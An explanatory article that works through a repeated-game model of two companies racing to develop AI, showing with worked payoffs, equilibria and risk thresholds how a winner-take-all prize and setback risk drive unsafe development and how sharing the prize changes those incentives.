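# Safe or fast: a repeated-game model of the AI development race with a hidden end and a winner-take-all prize

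## The rules of the game, with one race played through

The AI development race game is a small model from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two companies race to develop a technology. In every round, each chooses either Safe development, which is slower, or Unsafe development, which is faster and pays more immediately. Neither knows which round will be the last. When the race ends, the company in front wins a prize far larger than anything it earned along the way, but if it chose Unsafe in earlier rounds, it may then lose the prize and all its other earnings. Researchers use the game to isolate the question of why a company would cut corners on safety when it could lose everything by doing so.

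A company might develop AI unsafely because it likes risk, thinks the risk is small, or fears that a rival will finish first. In a real industry these motives are mixed, and an outsider can rarely tell how likely a disaster was when a company made its decision. In the game, the organisers set that likelihood and tell both players what it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) kept the competition between the companies the same and varied only the size of the risk, to test whether people respond to the danger or to each other.

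### The rules

Both companies choose at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other does. A Safe round moves a company 1 step forward and an Unsafe round moves it 1.5 steps. The running total of steps is the company's progress. Each round also pays something at once, and the amount depends on both choices:

| Payoff to a company that plays | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
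| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After round five and each later round, it ends with probability 0.2, so one race in five stops at exactly five rounds. An event with probability 0.2 takes 1/0.2 = 5 tries on average, and the first try comes at the end of round five, so the average race lasts 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 rounds.

The company with more progress at the end receives a prize of 100 units, and companies that tie receive 50 each. The prize is large compared with the round payoffs. Over nine rounds, a company would earn 9 units by always playing Safe against a Safe rival, and only 21.6 by always playing Unsafe against one. In the experiment, 100 units were worth £2, so the stakes were small, but the incentives depend on the relative sizes of the payoffs.

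Then comes the setback. Write p for the maximum risk, a number that the organisers fix before the race and that both players know. A winner suffers a setback with probability

p × (number of its Unsafe rounds ÷ number of all rounds).

A winner that always played Unsafe faces the full risk p, one that played Unsafe in a third of its rounds faces a third of p, and one that always played Safe faces no risk. The setback wipes out everything the company earned in the race, including its round payoffs. If the companies tie, each one's risk depends on its own share of Unsafe rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game with p at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

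A company that finishes behind gets no share of the prize, but it faces no setback, however often it played Unsafe, so it is certain to keep its round payoffs. A possible reason for this rule is that a product that never reaches the front of the market has little chance to fail on a large scale. The rule also means that a setback harms only the company that suffers it, not the other company or anyone outside the race.

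### Where the four round payoffs come from

The numbers in the payoff table follow from three parameters. In each round, the two companies share a market worth b = 4 in proportion to their speed. A Safe company has speed 1 and an Unsafe company has speed s = 1.5. A Safe company also pays a safety cost c = 1 out of its share.

- Both play Safe: the speeds are equal, so each gets 4/2 = 2, and after the safety cost each keeps 1.
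- One plays Safe and the other Unsafe: the speeds add up to 2.5. The Safe company gets 4 × 1/2.5 = 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after the cost. The Unsafe company gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 and pays nothing.
- Both play Unsafe: the speeds are equal again, so each gets 4/2 = 2, with no cost to subtract.

The market is worth 4 whatever the companies do. If both companies are Safe, they spend half of it on safety, and if both are Unsafe, they keep all of it. Within a single round, safety is only a cost. Any benefit comes at the end of the race, through a smaller chance of a setback.

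The parameters are older than the rest of the game. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 research agenda by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, sketched a choice between a costlier, slower SAFE option and a faster UNSAFE one as a starting point for future models. *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, developed the idea into a model the same year, and the journal version followed in 2020. In that model, the race ended when a company completed a fixed number of steps, and in each round an Unsafe company had some probability of being found out and earning nothing for that round. With that probability at zero, the formulas give exactly the four payoffs above. Fernández Domingos and Han ran their experiment between June 2024 and July 2025 and released the paper in July 2026. They removed the detection, replaced the fixed number of steps with a hidden end, and used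 human players instead of simulated companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, released in August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had large language models play the same two-player game and added versions with up to five companies. Han is an author of all these works, so the game has been developed largely by one circle of collaborators.

### One race, round by round

Here is an invented race between companies A and B, with the maximum risk p at 0.6. A plays Safe in round one and then copies B's move from the previous round. B follows no particular rule. Each of the last three columns gives A's figure before B's. "Risk so far" is the probability that a company would suffer a setback if the race ended at that point with that company winning or tied.

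| Round | A plays | B plays | Round payoffs | Progress | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 / 2.4 | 1 / 1.5 | 0 / 0.60 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 / 2 | 2.5 / 3 | 0.30 / 0.60 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 / 0.6 | 4 / 4 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 / 1 | 6 / 6 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| 6 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 / 2.4 | 7 / 7.5 | 0.20 / 0.30 |

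B plays Unsafe in round one and moves half a step ahead. A responds by playing Unsafe in round two and catches up in round three, by which time B has returned to Safe. Both play Safe for the next two rounds. The race could have ended by chance after round five, with the companies tied, but it continues. In round six B plays Unsafe again while A plays Safe, and this time the race ends.

B has won by half a step. Its round payoffs come to 9.4, and three of its six rounds were Unsafe, so it faces a setback with probability 0.6 × 3/6 = 0.3. A's round payoffs come to 7.6. A also played Unsafe in two rounds, but this no longer matters because it finished behind.

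| Final score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B escapes the setback (probability 0.7) | 7.6 | 109.4 |
| B suffers the setback (probability 0.3) | 7.6 | 0 |

If the setback comes, the prize disappears rather than passing to A, the loser, so A ends up only slightly richer than the winner.

In the risk column, B's risk falls from 0.60 after the first round to 0.24 by the fifth, even though B plays Unsafe a second time in between. The risk of a setback depends on the share of Unsafe rounds, not their number, so every Safe round dilutes the earlier Unsafe ones. A company that plays Unsafe against a Safe rival gains half a step and keeps that gain until the rival makes it up, while the risk it took on shrinks with each Safe round it plays afterward.

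The human participants could follow nearly all of this as they played. They saw their own and their competitor's previous choice, the accumulated payoff, the accumulated risk and the current progress. The horizon was hidden only in that they did not know whether the current round was the last. The instructions gave the five-round minimum and the 20 per cent chance of stopping, and participants had to pass a comprehension test before the race began. The instructions also mistakenly put the average length at ten rounds, when the rule implies nine. Fernández Domingos and Han noticed this only when they analysed the data. They consider the error minor, which seems fair, as the 173 games lasted 9.56 rounds on average and individual races varied by far more than one round.

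### Dominance, repetition, expected payoff and equilibrium

One action *dominates* another if it yields a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In a single round of this game, Unsafe dominates Safe. It yields 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival, a gain of 1.4 in both cases.

In a single round of the race, two Unsafe companies get 2 each and two Safe companies get 1 each, so the dominant action, Unsafe, is also better for the pair. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that this order of payoffs makes the round a game called Deadlock. It differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who both take their dominant action end up worse off than if both had held back. If racing makes both companies worse off, the reason has to be the setback at the end, not the payoffs in the rounds.

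The race is a *repeated game*, in which the same two players face the same choice every round and can react to earlier rounds. A strategy is a plan for the whole race, not a single action. Always Safe and Always Unsafe use the same action whatever the rival does. Company A's rule in the invented race is Conditionally Safe. A company playing Conditionally Antisocial Safe copies its rival in the same way but opens with Unsafe. Because the game repeats, dominance in one round does not determine how to play the whole race. Choosing Unsafe earns an extra 1.4 now, but it also changes the company's progress and setback risk, and it may change what the rival does next, as B's opening move changed A's choice in round two.

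To compare plans whose results depend on luck, game theorists use the *expected payoff*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. At the end of round six, before chance decides whether B suffers a setback, B's expected payoff is 0.7 × 109.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 76.6. If B had played Safe in that round, the companies would have tied at 7 steps, each with 8 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. B's setback risk would have been 0.2, and its expected payoff 0.8 × 58 = 46.4. The final half step therefore raised B's risk from 0.2 to 0.3 but added about 30 units to its expected payoff. B could not know that the race would end there, though, and expected payoffs don't account for a dislike of risk, which might lead a company to prefer the option with the smaller figure.

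The same method works for whole strategies. When each company sticks to one action, its share of Unsafe rounds is fixed at either nothing or everything, and its earnings grow by the same amount each round, so it is enough to put in the average length of nine rounds. With p at 0.6 the four cases are:

- Always Safe against Always Safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59.
- Always Safe against Always Unsafe: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, with no prize.
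- Always Unsafe against Always Safe: 0.4 × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 48.6.
- Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe: 0.4 × (50 + 9 × 2) = 27.2.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose for now that Always Safe and Always Unsafe are the only strategies available. If both companies play Always Unsafe, each expects 27.2, and a company that switched alone to Always Safe would expect only 5.4, so this is an equilibrium. If both play Always Safe, each expects 59, and a company that switched alone would expect 48.6, so this is an equilibrium too. Two companies in the Unsafe equilibrium would each more than double their expected payoff if both switched, but a company that switched alone would lose the race. This is one possible answer to the opening question, and it doesn't require the companies to like risk or to misjudge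 how large it is.

This result depends on companies having only a few strategies to choose from, though. A company facing Always Safe doesn't need to play Unsafe in every round. A single Unsafe round puts it permanently half a step ahead, and in a nine-round race with p at 0.6, the setback risk from that round is only 0.6/9, or about 7 per cent. If such a strategy is allowed, two Always Safe companies are no longer in equilibrium.

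## Setback risk: when safe development pays

When the maximum risk p is 0.6, two companies choosing between Always Safe and Always Unsafe have two equilibria, both Safe or both Unsafe. A much smaller risk leaves only the Unsafe equilibrium, and a large enough risk leaves only the Safe one. These thresholds are easier to find by starting with a single round, in which a company has nothing to lose, and then adding the prize and the setback.

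### Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

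A round of the AI race, which is a Deadlock, contains the same temptation without the bad result. Here are the two orderings side by side, with Safe in the place of silence and the round payoffs in brackets:

| Result for a player | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Unsafe against a Safe rival (2.4) | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
| Second | Both Unsafe (2) | Both Safe |
| Third | Both Safe (1) | Both Unsafe |
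| Worst | Safe against an Unsafe rival (0.6) | Safe against an Unsafe rival |

Only the middle two rows differ. As long as safety costs something, a round of this race can't be a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other numbers are, because two Safe companies share the same market as two Unsafe ones but also pay for safety.

Whether the players can gain from cooperating depends on the middle rows. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, illustrates Deadlock with a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. Two such states have no common interest in an agreement, so Oye advised analysts to consider Deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict failed to realise a common interest. The advice fits a single round of the race. If that round were the whole game, a safety agreement would lower each company's payoff by one unit, and neither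 would have a reason to sign it.

### Adding the prize and the setback

The prize and the setback change the ordering. Against either fixed strategy, an Always Unsafe company wins or ties, so it keeps its earnings with probability 1 − p. The totals for an average race of nine rounds, already worked out for p = 0.6, then take this general form:

| Company | Rival | Earnings before the setback | Expected total |
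|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 59 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 | 121.6(1 − p) |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 | 68(1 − p) |

Fernández Domingos and Han compare these totals in pairs and derive three thresholds for p. Each threshold equals a company's gain from Unsafe play, before any setback, divided by what it risks losing.

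- **0.132: both companies would be better off Safe.** Two Unsafe companies split the prize just as two Safe ones do. All they gain is the safety cost, 9 units each over nine rounds, and each puts 68 units at stake to get it. The gain is worth the risk only while p is below 9/68, or 0.132.
- **0.515: Safe becomes the best reply to Safe.** Against an Always Safe rival, switching from Safe to Unsafe raises a company's earnings from 59 to 121.6, a gain of 62.6. It puts the whole 121.6 at stake, and 62.6/121.6 is 0.515.
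- **0.921: Unsafe stops being the best reply to Unsafe.** Against an Always Unsafe rival, the same switch raises earnings from 5.4 to 68, which is again a gain of 62.6. The stake is now only 68, and 62.6/68 is 0.921.

Switching from Safe to Unsafe gains a company the same amount in the last two cases, whether its rival plays Safe or Unsafe. The switch brings half the prize, by turning a tie into a win or a loss into a tie, plus 1.4 units in each of nine rounds. But a company can lose the whole prize if it races alone, and only half if its rival races too. Safe play is therefore harder to justify against an Unsafe rival.

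The thresholds divide the possible values of p into four regions. Oye's essay also describes Stag Hunt, in which hunters can trap a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter likes the shared stag best, but a hunter whose partners leave gets nothing at all. He calls a situation Harmony when nobody gains from defecting. Set against his orderings, the race looks like this:

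| Maximum risk p | Kind of game | Equilibria if only Always Safe and Always Unsafe exist |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Deadlock | Both Unsafe |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both Unsafe |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Stag Hunt | Both Safe, or both Unsafe |
| Above 0.921 | Harmony | Both Safe |

So the race contains a prisoner's dilemma only within one range of risk. These boundaries hold for a prize of 100 and would all change with a different prize.

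The three risk levels in the experiment give the following expected totals. The column for p = 0.3 is an addition, since none of the three levels falls in the prisoner's dilemma band:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 85.1 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 47.6 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

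At p = 0.1 the race is still a Deadlock, but only narrowly. Two companies expect 61.2 each if both play Unsafe and 59 each if both play Safe, so participants in this condition had no common interest in safety. A pair that played Unsafe throughout was doing about as well as a pair could.

At p = 0.3 both companies would prefer mutual safety, by 59 to 47.6, but trust alone would not sustain an agreement to stay Safe. Even a company that is certain the other will keep its word can raise its own total from 59 to 85.1 by breaking the agreement. The companies would therefore need some way to punish a breach.

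At p = 0.6, a company that is sure its rival will stay Safe no longer gains by breaking the same agreement. But if it stays Safe and its rival does not, it gets 5.4.

At p = 0.9 the race still formally has two equilibria, but the Unsafe one is fragile. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe yields 6.8 and Safe yields 5.4, a difference worth less than three pence in the experiment. The 6.8 is also an average over a 10% chance of 68 and a 90% chance of nothing, while the 5.4 carries no setback risk. Even a mild dislike of risk would reverse the choice, so for most real decision-makers the Safe region probably begins well below 0.921.

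The prize and the setback are enough to create a social dilemma, a situation in which individual incentives lead a group to a result that its members like less than another they could have reached. Fernández Domingos and Han credit the repeated structure of the race with turning a harmless round into such a dilemma, but it also arises in a race of one round with the same prize and setback. Two Safe companies would get 51 each and two Unsafe ones 52(1 − p), so both would be better off Safe once p passed 0.02. Unsafe would still be the better reply to a Safe rival until p reached 0.50. Extra rounds raise the first threshold, because each round adds one unit to what two Unsafe companies save.

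The uppermost threshold depends on the assumption that a setback wipes out the round payoffs as well as the prize. If it wiped out only the prize, two Always Unsafe companies would each keep 18 units even when a setback was certain. A Safe company earns only 5.4 against an Unsafe one, so Safe would never be the better reply to an Unsafe rival, and the Harmony region would disappear.

### When the result depends on expectations

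When the setback risk is below 0.515, a company can choose without considering what its rival will do. The same is true of the suspects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, who each need to know only their own payoffs because one action is better whatever the other does. Between 0.515 and 0.921, each company's best choice depends on what the other will do.

A short calculation shows how confident a company has to be. Suppose it believes that its rival is Always Safe with probability q, and otherwise Always Unsafe. Unsafe play gains it 62.6 in either case. Its stake is 121.6 if the rival is Safe and 68 if not, which averages 68 + 53.6q. Safe is therefore the better choice when

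p × (68 + 53.6q) > 62.6.

At p = 0.6 this requires q to be above 0.68, so a company that puts the chance of its rival being Safe at only 60 per cent should race. At p = 0.9, q needs to be above only about 0.03. The two conditions fall in the same region and have the same equilibria, but Safe play requires far less trust in the rival at p = 0.9.

The same figures apply to a large population of companies that meet in pairs and gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. Fernández Domingos and Han note that such a population settles at one of the two extremes, with an unstable mixture in between. At p = 0.6, that mixture is 68 per cent Always Safe. If the share of Always Safe companies starts above that level, it rises until every company is safe, and if it starts below, it falls to zero. A population that started evenly divided would therefore end up Unsafe, even though every company would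 be better off if all were Always Safe.

Han and colleagues applied a standard test for such cases to the finish-line race, the older model with a fixed number of steps. A strategy is *risk-dominant* if it does better against a rival that is equally likely to use either strategy. With q set to one half in the formula above, Safe is risk-dominant when p exceeds 62.6/94.8, or 0.660. Unsafe is therefore risk-dominant in the 0.6 condition, and Safe is in the 0.9 condition.

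Their older analysis divided the race into three zones, using this test and a second one, which outcome is better for both companies. In the innovation zone, Unsafe play is better for both companies and imitation favours it. In the compliance zone, the same is true of Safe play. In the dilemma zone between them, both companies would be better off playing Safe, but imitation leads them to play Unsafe. With an Unsafe speed of 1.5 and a prize much larger than the round payoffs, the dilemma zone in the finish-line race runs from p = 0.33 to p = 0.78. In the game with the hidden horizon, the same two tests give a dilemma zone from p = 0.132 to p = 0.660.

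Much of the difference comes from how speed works in the two versions. In the finish-line race, two Unsafe companies complete the required steps in two-thirds as many rounds as two Safe ones. Because the model measures payoffs per round, finishing sooner benefits both companies enough to justify some risk. In the newer game, the length of the race doesn't depend on what the companies do, so two Unsafe companies reach the prize no sooner than two Safe ones, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

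Han and colleagues concluded that regulating for safety helps in the dilemma zone but does harm in the innovation zone, where it stops companies from taking a risk worth taking. This conclusion holds in the newer game if only the two companies' earnings count. It would need revising if a setback also harmed outsiders, whose losses those earnings don't include.

### Risk as a share of rounds

The risk rule is unusual in two ways. It makes the risk proportional to the share of Unsafe rounds, and it exempts the loser. Neither feature affects the thresholds. An Always Safe company has a share of zero and an Always Unsafe company has a share of one, so any rule that sets the same risk at those two shares would give the same four totals. An Always Unsafe company never finishes behind, so the exemption never applies to it. Both features matter once a company mixes the two actions.

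The share rule comes from the finish-line race. It is a natural way to describe a company's habits, but in a race of unknown length it oddly makes the penalty for a single Unsafe round depend on how many other rounds are played.

Consider two companies that have played Safe from the start and are tied. In the last round one of them plays Unsafe and wins by half a step. Even with p at 0.9, the highest risk in the experiment, the choice pays handsomely:

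| Race ends after | Setback risk from one Unsafe round | Expected total with that round | Total if it had stayed Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.18 | 87.2 | 55 |
| 10 rounds | 0.09 | 101.4 | 60 |
| 20 rounds | 0.045 | 115.9 | 70 |

In the ten-round case, for example, the company earns 9 units from its Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe one and 100 from the prize, and it keeps this total of 111.4 with probability 0.91. Even raising p to its limit of 1 wouldn't deter the company, because it would still expect 85.1 instead of 55 in a five-round race. The threshold of 0.515, above which Safe is the best reply to Safe, thus applies only to a company that must choose between always racing and never racing.

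The longer a company's record, the less one Unsafe round adds to its risk, whether the earlier rounds were Safe or Unsafe. After nine Safe rounds, an Unsafe round would raise the risk displayed on participants' screens from zero to 0.09. A company that has played Unsafe nine times would stay at a risk of 0.9 if it did so again and fall to 0.81 if it played Safe, which is also a difference of 0.09. A Safe record does keep the total risk low enough for the company to have a good chance of collecting the prize.

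By the same logic, each Unsafe round adds p divided by the final number of rounds to a company's risk, whether it comes early or late. But a company that waits knows more about that final number. In round one, the race could still end after only five rounds. By round fifteen, the company knows that the race will last at least fifteen rounds, so one Unsafe choice can add at most p/15 to its risk.

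This dilution makes overtaking a Safe rival less risky, but the prize is large enough to make overtaking worthwhile without it. One can check this by replacing the share rule with a fixed chance of disaster in each Unsafe round, which later Safe rounds do not reduce. That chance must be about 0.226 for nine Unsafe rounds to produce the same total risk of 0.9. In a five-round race, the company in the table would then expect about 82 units from a late Unsafe round, compared with 55 from staying Safe. In a twenty-round race, it would expect about 94 compared with 70. The gain is smaller than under the share rule, especially in a long race.

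Which rule is more realistic depends on what causes disasters. The share rule averages over a company's history, which seems reasonable if disasters result from the general quality of its work. But it understates the danger if they result from one untested component, because careful work on the other parts doesn't remove the fault.

### Losers never face the draw

The finish-line race already exempted losers from setback risk, but only implicitly. According to its description, Unsafe companies may suffer a setback and lose what they have earned. In its payoff formulas, however, a Conditionally Safe company that meets an Always Unsafe one loses the race with no deduction for risk, even though it plays Unsafe in every round after a Safe first one. The newer game makes this exemption an explicit rule.

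Pham and colleagues write that this asymmetry makes Unsafe development "a genuine gamble rather than a free speed advantage". That is true for a company in front, but a company that cannot catch up can play Unsafe without ever facing the setback risk it adds. Suppose a company plays Safe in round one against an Always Unsafe rival. It falls half a step behind and can never recover the distance, because the rival moves at full speed in every round. Each later Unsafe round earns it 2 units instead of 0.6. If it plays Unsafe for the rest of an average race, it earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 units, with no chance of losing them to a setback.

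This is a decent payoff when the risk is high. If the company had also played Unsafe in round one, the two would have tied, and its expected payoff at p = 0.9 would have been only 6.8. Fernández Domingos and Han observe that when the setback is costly enough, "deliberately staying behind is safer than winning". Winning can even leave an unsafe company worse off. At p = 0.9, an Always Unsafe company that beats a Safe rival expects 12.2 units, including the prize. Its round payoffs alone come to 21.6, and it would have kept all of that if it had somehow finished second.

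Without the exemption, a trailing company would have to be more careful at this level of risk. In a nine-round race with p at 0.9, the company that played Unsafe in its last eight rounds would face a setback with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, which would reduce its 16.6 units to an expected 3.3. It would do better to stay Safe throughout and collect 5.4. With p at 0.6, Unsafe would earn an expected 7.7 or so, which still beats staying Safe throughout, but by much less than with the exemption.

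A company is rarely certain to lose, however, because nobody knows when the race will end. A company one full step behind a Safe rival cannot win in the current round, so if the race stops there, an Unsafe choice has done it no harm. If the race goes on and the company catches up, its earlier Unsafe rounds count toward its risk. Unsafe play therefore endangers a company that is behind but still in contention only if that company succeeds.

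## What the winner-take-all prize does

A trailing company that draws level raises its prize from nothing to 50 units, and another half step raises it to 100. A company that finishes further ahead still collects 100.

The table gives a company's prize at different final distances from a rival that has made 10 steps. The last column gives its prize under another rule, which divides the same 100 units in proportion to progress.

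| Final position | Winner-take-all prize | Prize in proportion to progress |
|---|---|---|
| One step behind | 0 | 47.4 |
| Half a step behind | 0 | 48.7 |
| Level | 50 | 50 |
| Half a step ahead | 100 | 51.2 |
| One step ahead | 100 | 52.4 |

Near a tie, half a step is worth 50 units under the first rule and a little over 1 under the second. For comparison, an Unsafe round yields 1.4 units more than a Safe one. The size of the prize and the jump at the tie affect the incentive to race in different ways.

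### A larger prize

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the prize at 100 in every race, but their formulas work for any value. Call the prize B. A company that switches from Always Safe to Always Unsafe gains half the prize plus 12.6 units, which is 1.4 in each of nine rounds. Dividing each gain by what the company puts at stake, as before, gives the thresholds for the maximum risk p:

- Both companies are better off Safe when p is above 9 ÷ (B/2 + 18).
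- Safe is the best reply to Safe when p is above (B/2 + 12.6) ÷ (B + 21.6).
- Unsafe is the best reply to Unsafe when p is below (B/2 + 12.6) ÷ (B/2 + 18).

| Prize | Both better off Safe above | Safe is best reply to Safe above | Unsafe is best reply to Unsafe below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Growing without limit | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

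The first threshold falls because two Unsafe companies each save only 9 units in safety costs, however large the prize is. With a prize of 1,000, each risks 518 units to save those 9.

The second threshold hardly changes as the prize grows, because a larger prize raises both what an Unsafe company can gain and what it can lose. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe company gains half the prize by winning instead of tying, but it risks losing the whole prize to the setback. Once the prize is much larger than the round payoffs, the possible gain is half the amount at risk.

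Against an Unsafe rival, a company gains half the prize by racing and can lose no more than that. The ratio of the gain to the possible loss approaches one as the prize grows, so with a very large prize, almost no level of risk makes it worthwhile to stay Safe against a rival that races.

A larger prize therefore widens the range of risk in which two companies can be stuck in a race that harms both, from 0.50–0.70 with no prize to 0.02–0.99 with a prize of 1,000. It also makes the race more harmful. At p = 0.6, two companies that both race are each worse off than if both had stayed Safe, by about 2 units with no prize, 32 with a prize of 100 and 302 with a prize of 1,000. Yet the risk needed to deter the first company from defecting stays close to one half at every prize size. A regulator who cut the prize from 1,000 to 100 and left it winner-take-all would reduce the damage from a race without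 making the first defection any less attractive.

### Sharing the prize

If the companies instead split the prize of 100 in proportion to their progress, with the setback rule unchanged, an Always Unsafe company gets 60 units and an Always Safe rival gets 40, however long the race lasts. This is because the unsafe company moves 1.5 steps for each step its rival takes.

Against a Safe rival, switching to Unsafe raises a company's earnings before any setback from 59 to 60 + 21.6 = 81.6. Against an Unsafe rival, it raises them from 40 + 5.4 = 45.4 to 68. The gain is 22.6 in both cases, compared with 62.6 under winner-take-all. Safe becomes the best reply to Safe at p = 22.6/81.6 = 0.28, and Unsafe stops being the best reply to Unsafe at p = 22.6/68 = 0.33. The threshold above which both companies earn more if both are Safe than if both are Unsafe stays at p = 0.13, because two companies that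 behave alike split the prize equally under either rule.

Under winner-take-all, at a risk of p = 0.6, a company has to be fairly sure that its rival will stay Safe for Safe to be the better choice. If the prize is shared, Safe is better whatever the rival does. Against a Safe rival it earns 59, compared with 32.6 for Unsafe, and against an Unsafe rival it earns 45.4, compared with 27.2. At p = 0.1, Unsafe remains the better choice against both, even with a shared prize.

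Intermediate rules are possible too. Suppose the Always Unsafe company gets some fixed share of the prize when it meets an Always Safe rival:

| Share for the Unsafe company | Safe is best reply to Safe above | Unsafe is best reply to Unsafe below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 60% (proportional to progress) | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 100% (winner-take-all) | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The risk needed to deter a first defector depends strongly on how the prize is divided, though it hardly depends on the prize's size. Sharing the prize also reverses part of the effect of its size. If the prize is 1,000 and the companies divide it in proportion to progress, Safe becomes the best reply to Safe at p = 0.18 instead of 0.28, because a company that plays Unsafe gains a tenth of the prize but risks losing six-tenths of it.

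Sharing the prize also helps deter a late dash past a Safe rival, which no level of risk could deter under winner-take-all. If two companies play Safe for eight rounds and one then plays Unsafe in the ninth and last, its earnings before accounting for the setback rise from 59 to 110.4 under winner-take-all, but only to 61.8 with a shared prize. The dash adds p/9 to the company's risk, so with a shared prize it is no longer worthwhile once p is above about 0.40.

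Between 0.28 and 0.40, a company facing an Always Safe rival in a nine-round race would still do best by playing Unsafe in a few rounds, but would gain less than 2 units from doing so.

### A prize that comes sooner

In Han and colleagues' finish-line race, speed also brings the prize sooner. The W steps take W rounds at Safe speed but only W/s rounds at Unsafe speed s. Success in the model is the average payoff per round.

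Han and colleagues often use a prize B of 10,000, a race of W = 100 steps and a speed s of 1.5. Two Safe companies share the prize after 100 rounds, so each gets 5,000/100 = 50 per round. Two Unsafe companies share it after about 67 rounds, so each gets 75 per round. The market adds at most 2.4 per round, which is small enough to ignore here.

| Company | Rival | Prize per round, before the setback | With these numbers |
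|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | B/2W | 50 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | sB/W | 150 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | sB/2W | 75 |

Allowing for the setback, two Safe companies do better than two Unsafe ones if B/2W is greater than (1 − p) × sB/2W. The prize and the length of the race cancel out, which leaves 1 > (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

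At s = 1.5 this is 0.33. In words, the risk has to outweigh the time that both companies save.

Imitation leads a population to Safe play if Always Safe is risk-dominant, which it is when the sum of its two payoffs exceeds the sum for Always Unsafe: B/2W + 0 > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/2W). The right-hand side is (1 − p) × 3sB/2W, so the condition becomes 1 > (1 − p) × 3s, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At an Unsafe speed of s = 1.5, imitation favours racing up to a risk of 0.78. This threshold and the lower one, up to which racing is better for both companies, are the borders between the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. A higher Unsafe speed raises both thresholds. At s = 3, racing is better for both companies up to a risk of 0.67, and imitation favours it up to 0.89.

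Speed matters much less in the hidden-horizon game, because a company that is already sure to finish ahead gains no more of the prize by finishing further ahead. Both companies are better off playing Safe when the risk is above 0.13, whether s is 1.5 or 3. Doubling s over that range raises the risk at which Safe becomes the best reply to Safe only from 0.515 to 0.535.

At the same level of risk, companies can face different kinds of game in the two models. At p = 0.6, Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival in the hidden-horizon game if the choice is between Always Safe and Always Unsafe. In the finish-line race, against a Safe rival, an Unsafe company expects 0.4 × 150 = 60 per round and a Safe company gets 50. Racing is therefore the better choice even for a company that fully trusts its rival to play Safe, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

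### Early and late regimes

All this assumes that the prize is large even when divided by the number of rounds it takes to win. Han and colleagues call this the early regime, where B/W, the prize per round, is much greater than b, the market that the companies share each round. In the late regime, winning takes so many steps that B/W is much smaller than b, and companies care about the market instead. For example, a prize of 10,000 over a million steps is worth a hundredth of a unit per round. The hidden-horizon experiment is on the early side, but not by much, since a prize of 100 over nine rounds is worth about 11 units a round, against a market of 4.

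In the late regime, if nobody detects unsafe development, two Safe companies earn 1 per round and two Unsafe ones expect 2(1 − p). Safe is better for both from p = 0.50. Always Safe is risk-dominant when 1 + 0.6 exceeds (1 − p)(2.4 + 2), which requires p above 0.64. The hidden-horizon game gives the same two numbers when its prize is zero. With a very large prize, the models part:

| Threshold for p | Hidden horizon | Finish line, s = 1.5 |
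|---|---|---|
| Prize negligible: both better off Safe above | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prize negligible: Always Safe risk-dominant above | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Prize dominant: both better off Safe above | 0 | 0.33 |
| Prize dominant: Always Safe risk-dominant above | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The gap in the last two rows comes entirely from counting payoffs per round. If the finish-line model counted total payoffs instead, two Safe companies would get 5,000 each and two Unsafe companies would get 5,000(1 − p) each, so with any risk, both would do better if both played Safe. The thresholds would fall to 0 and 0.67, as in the hidden-horizon game.

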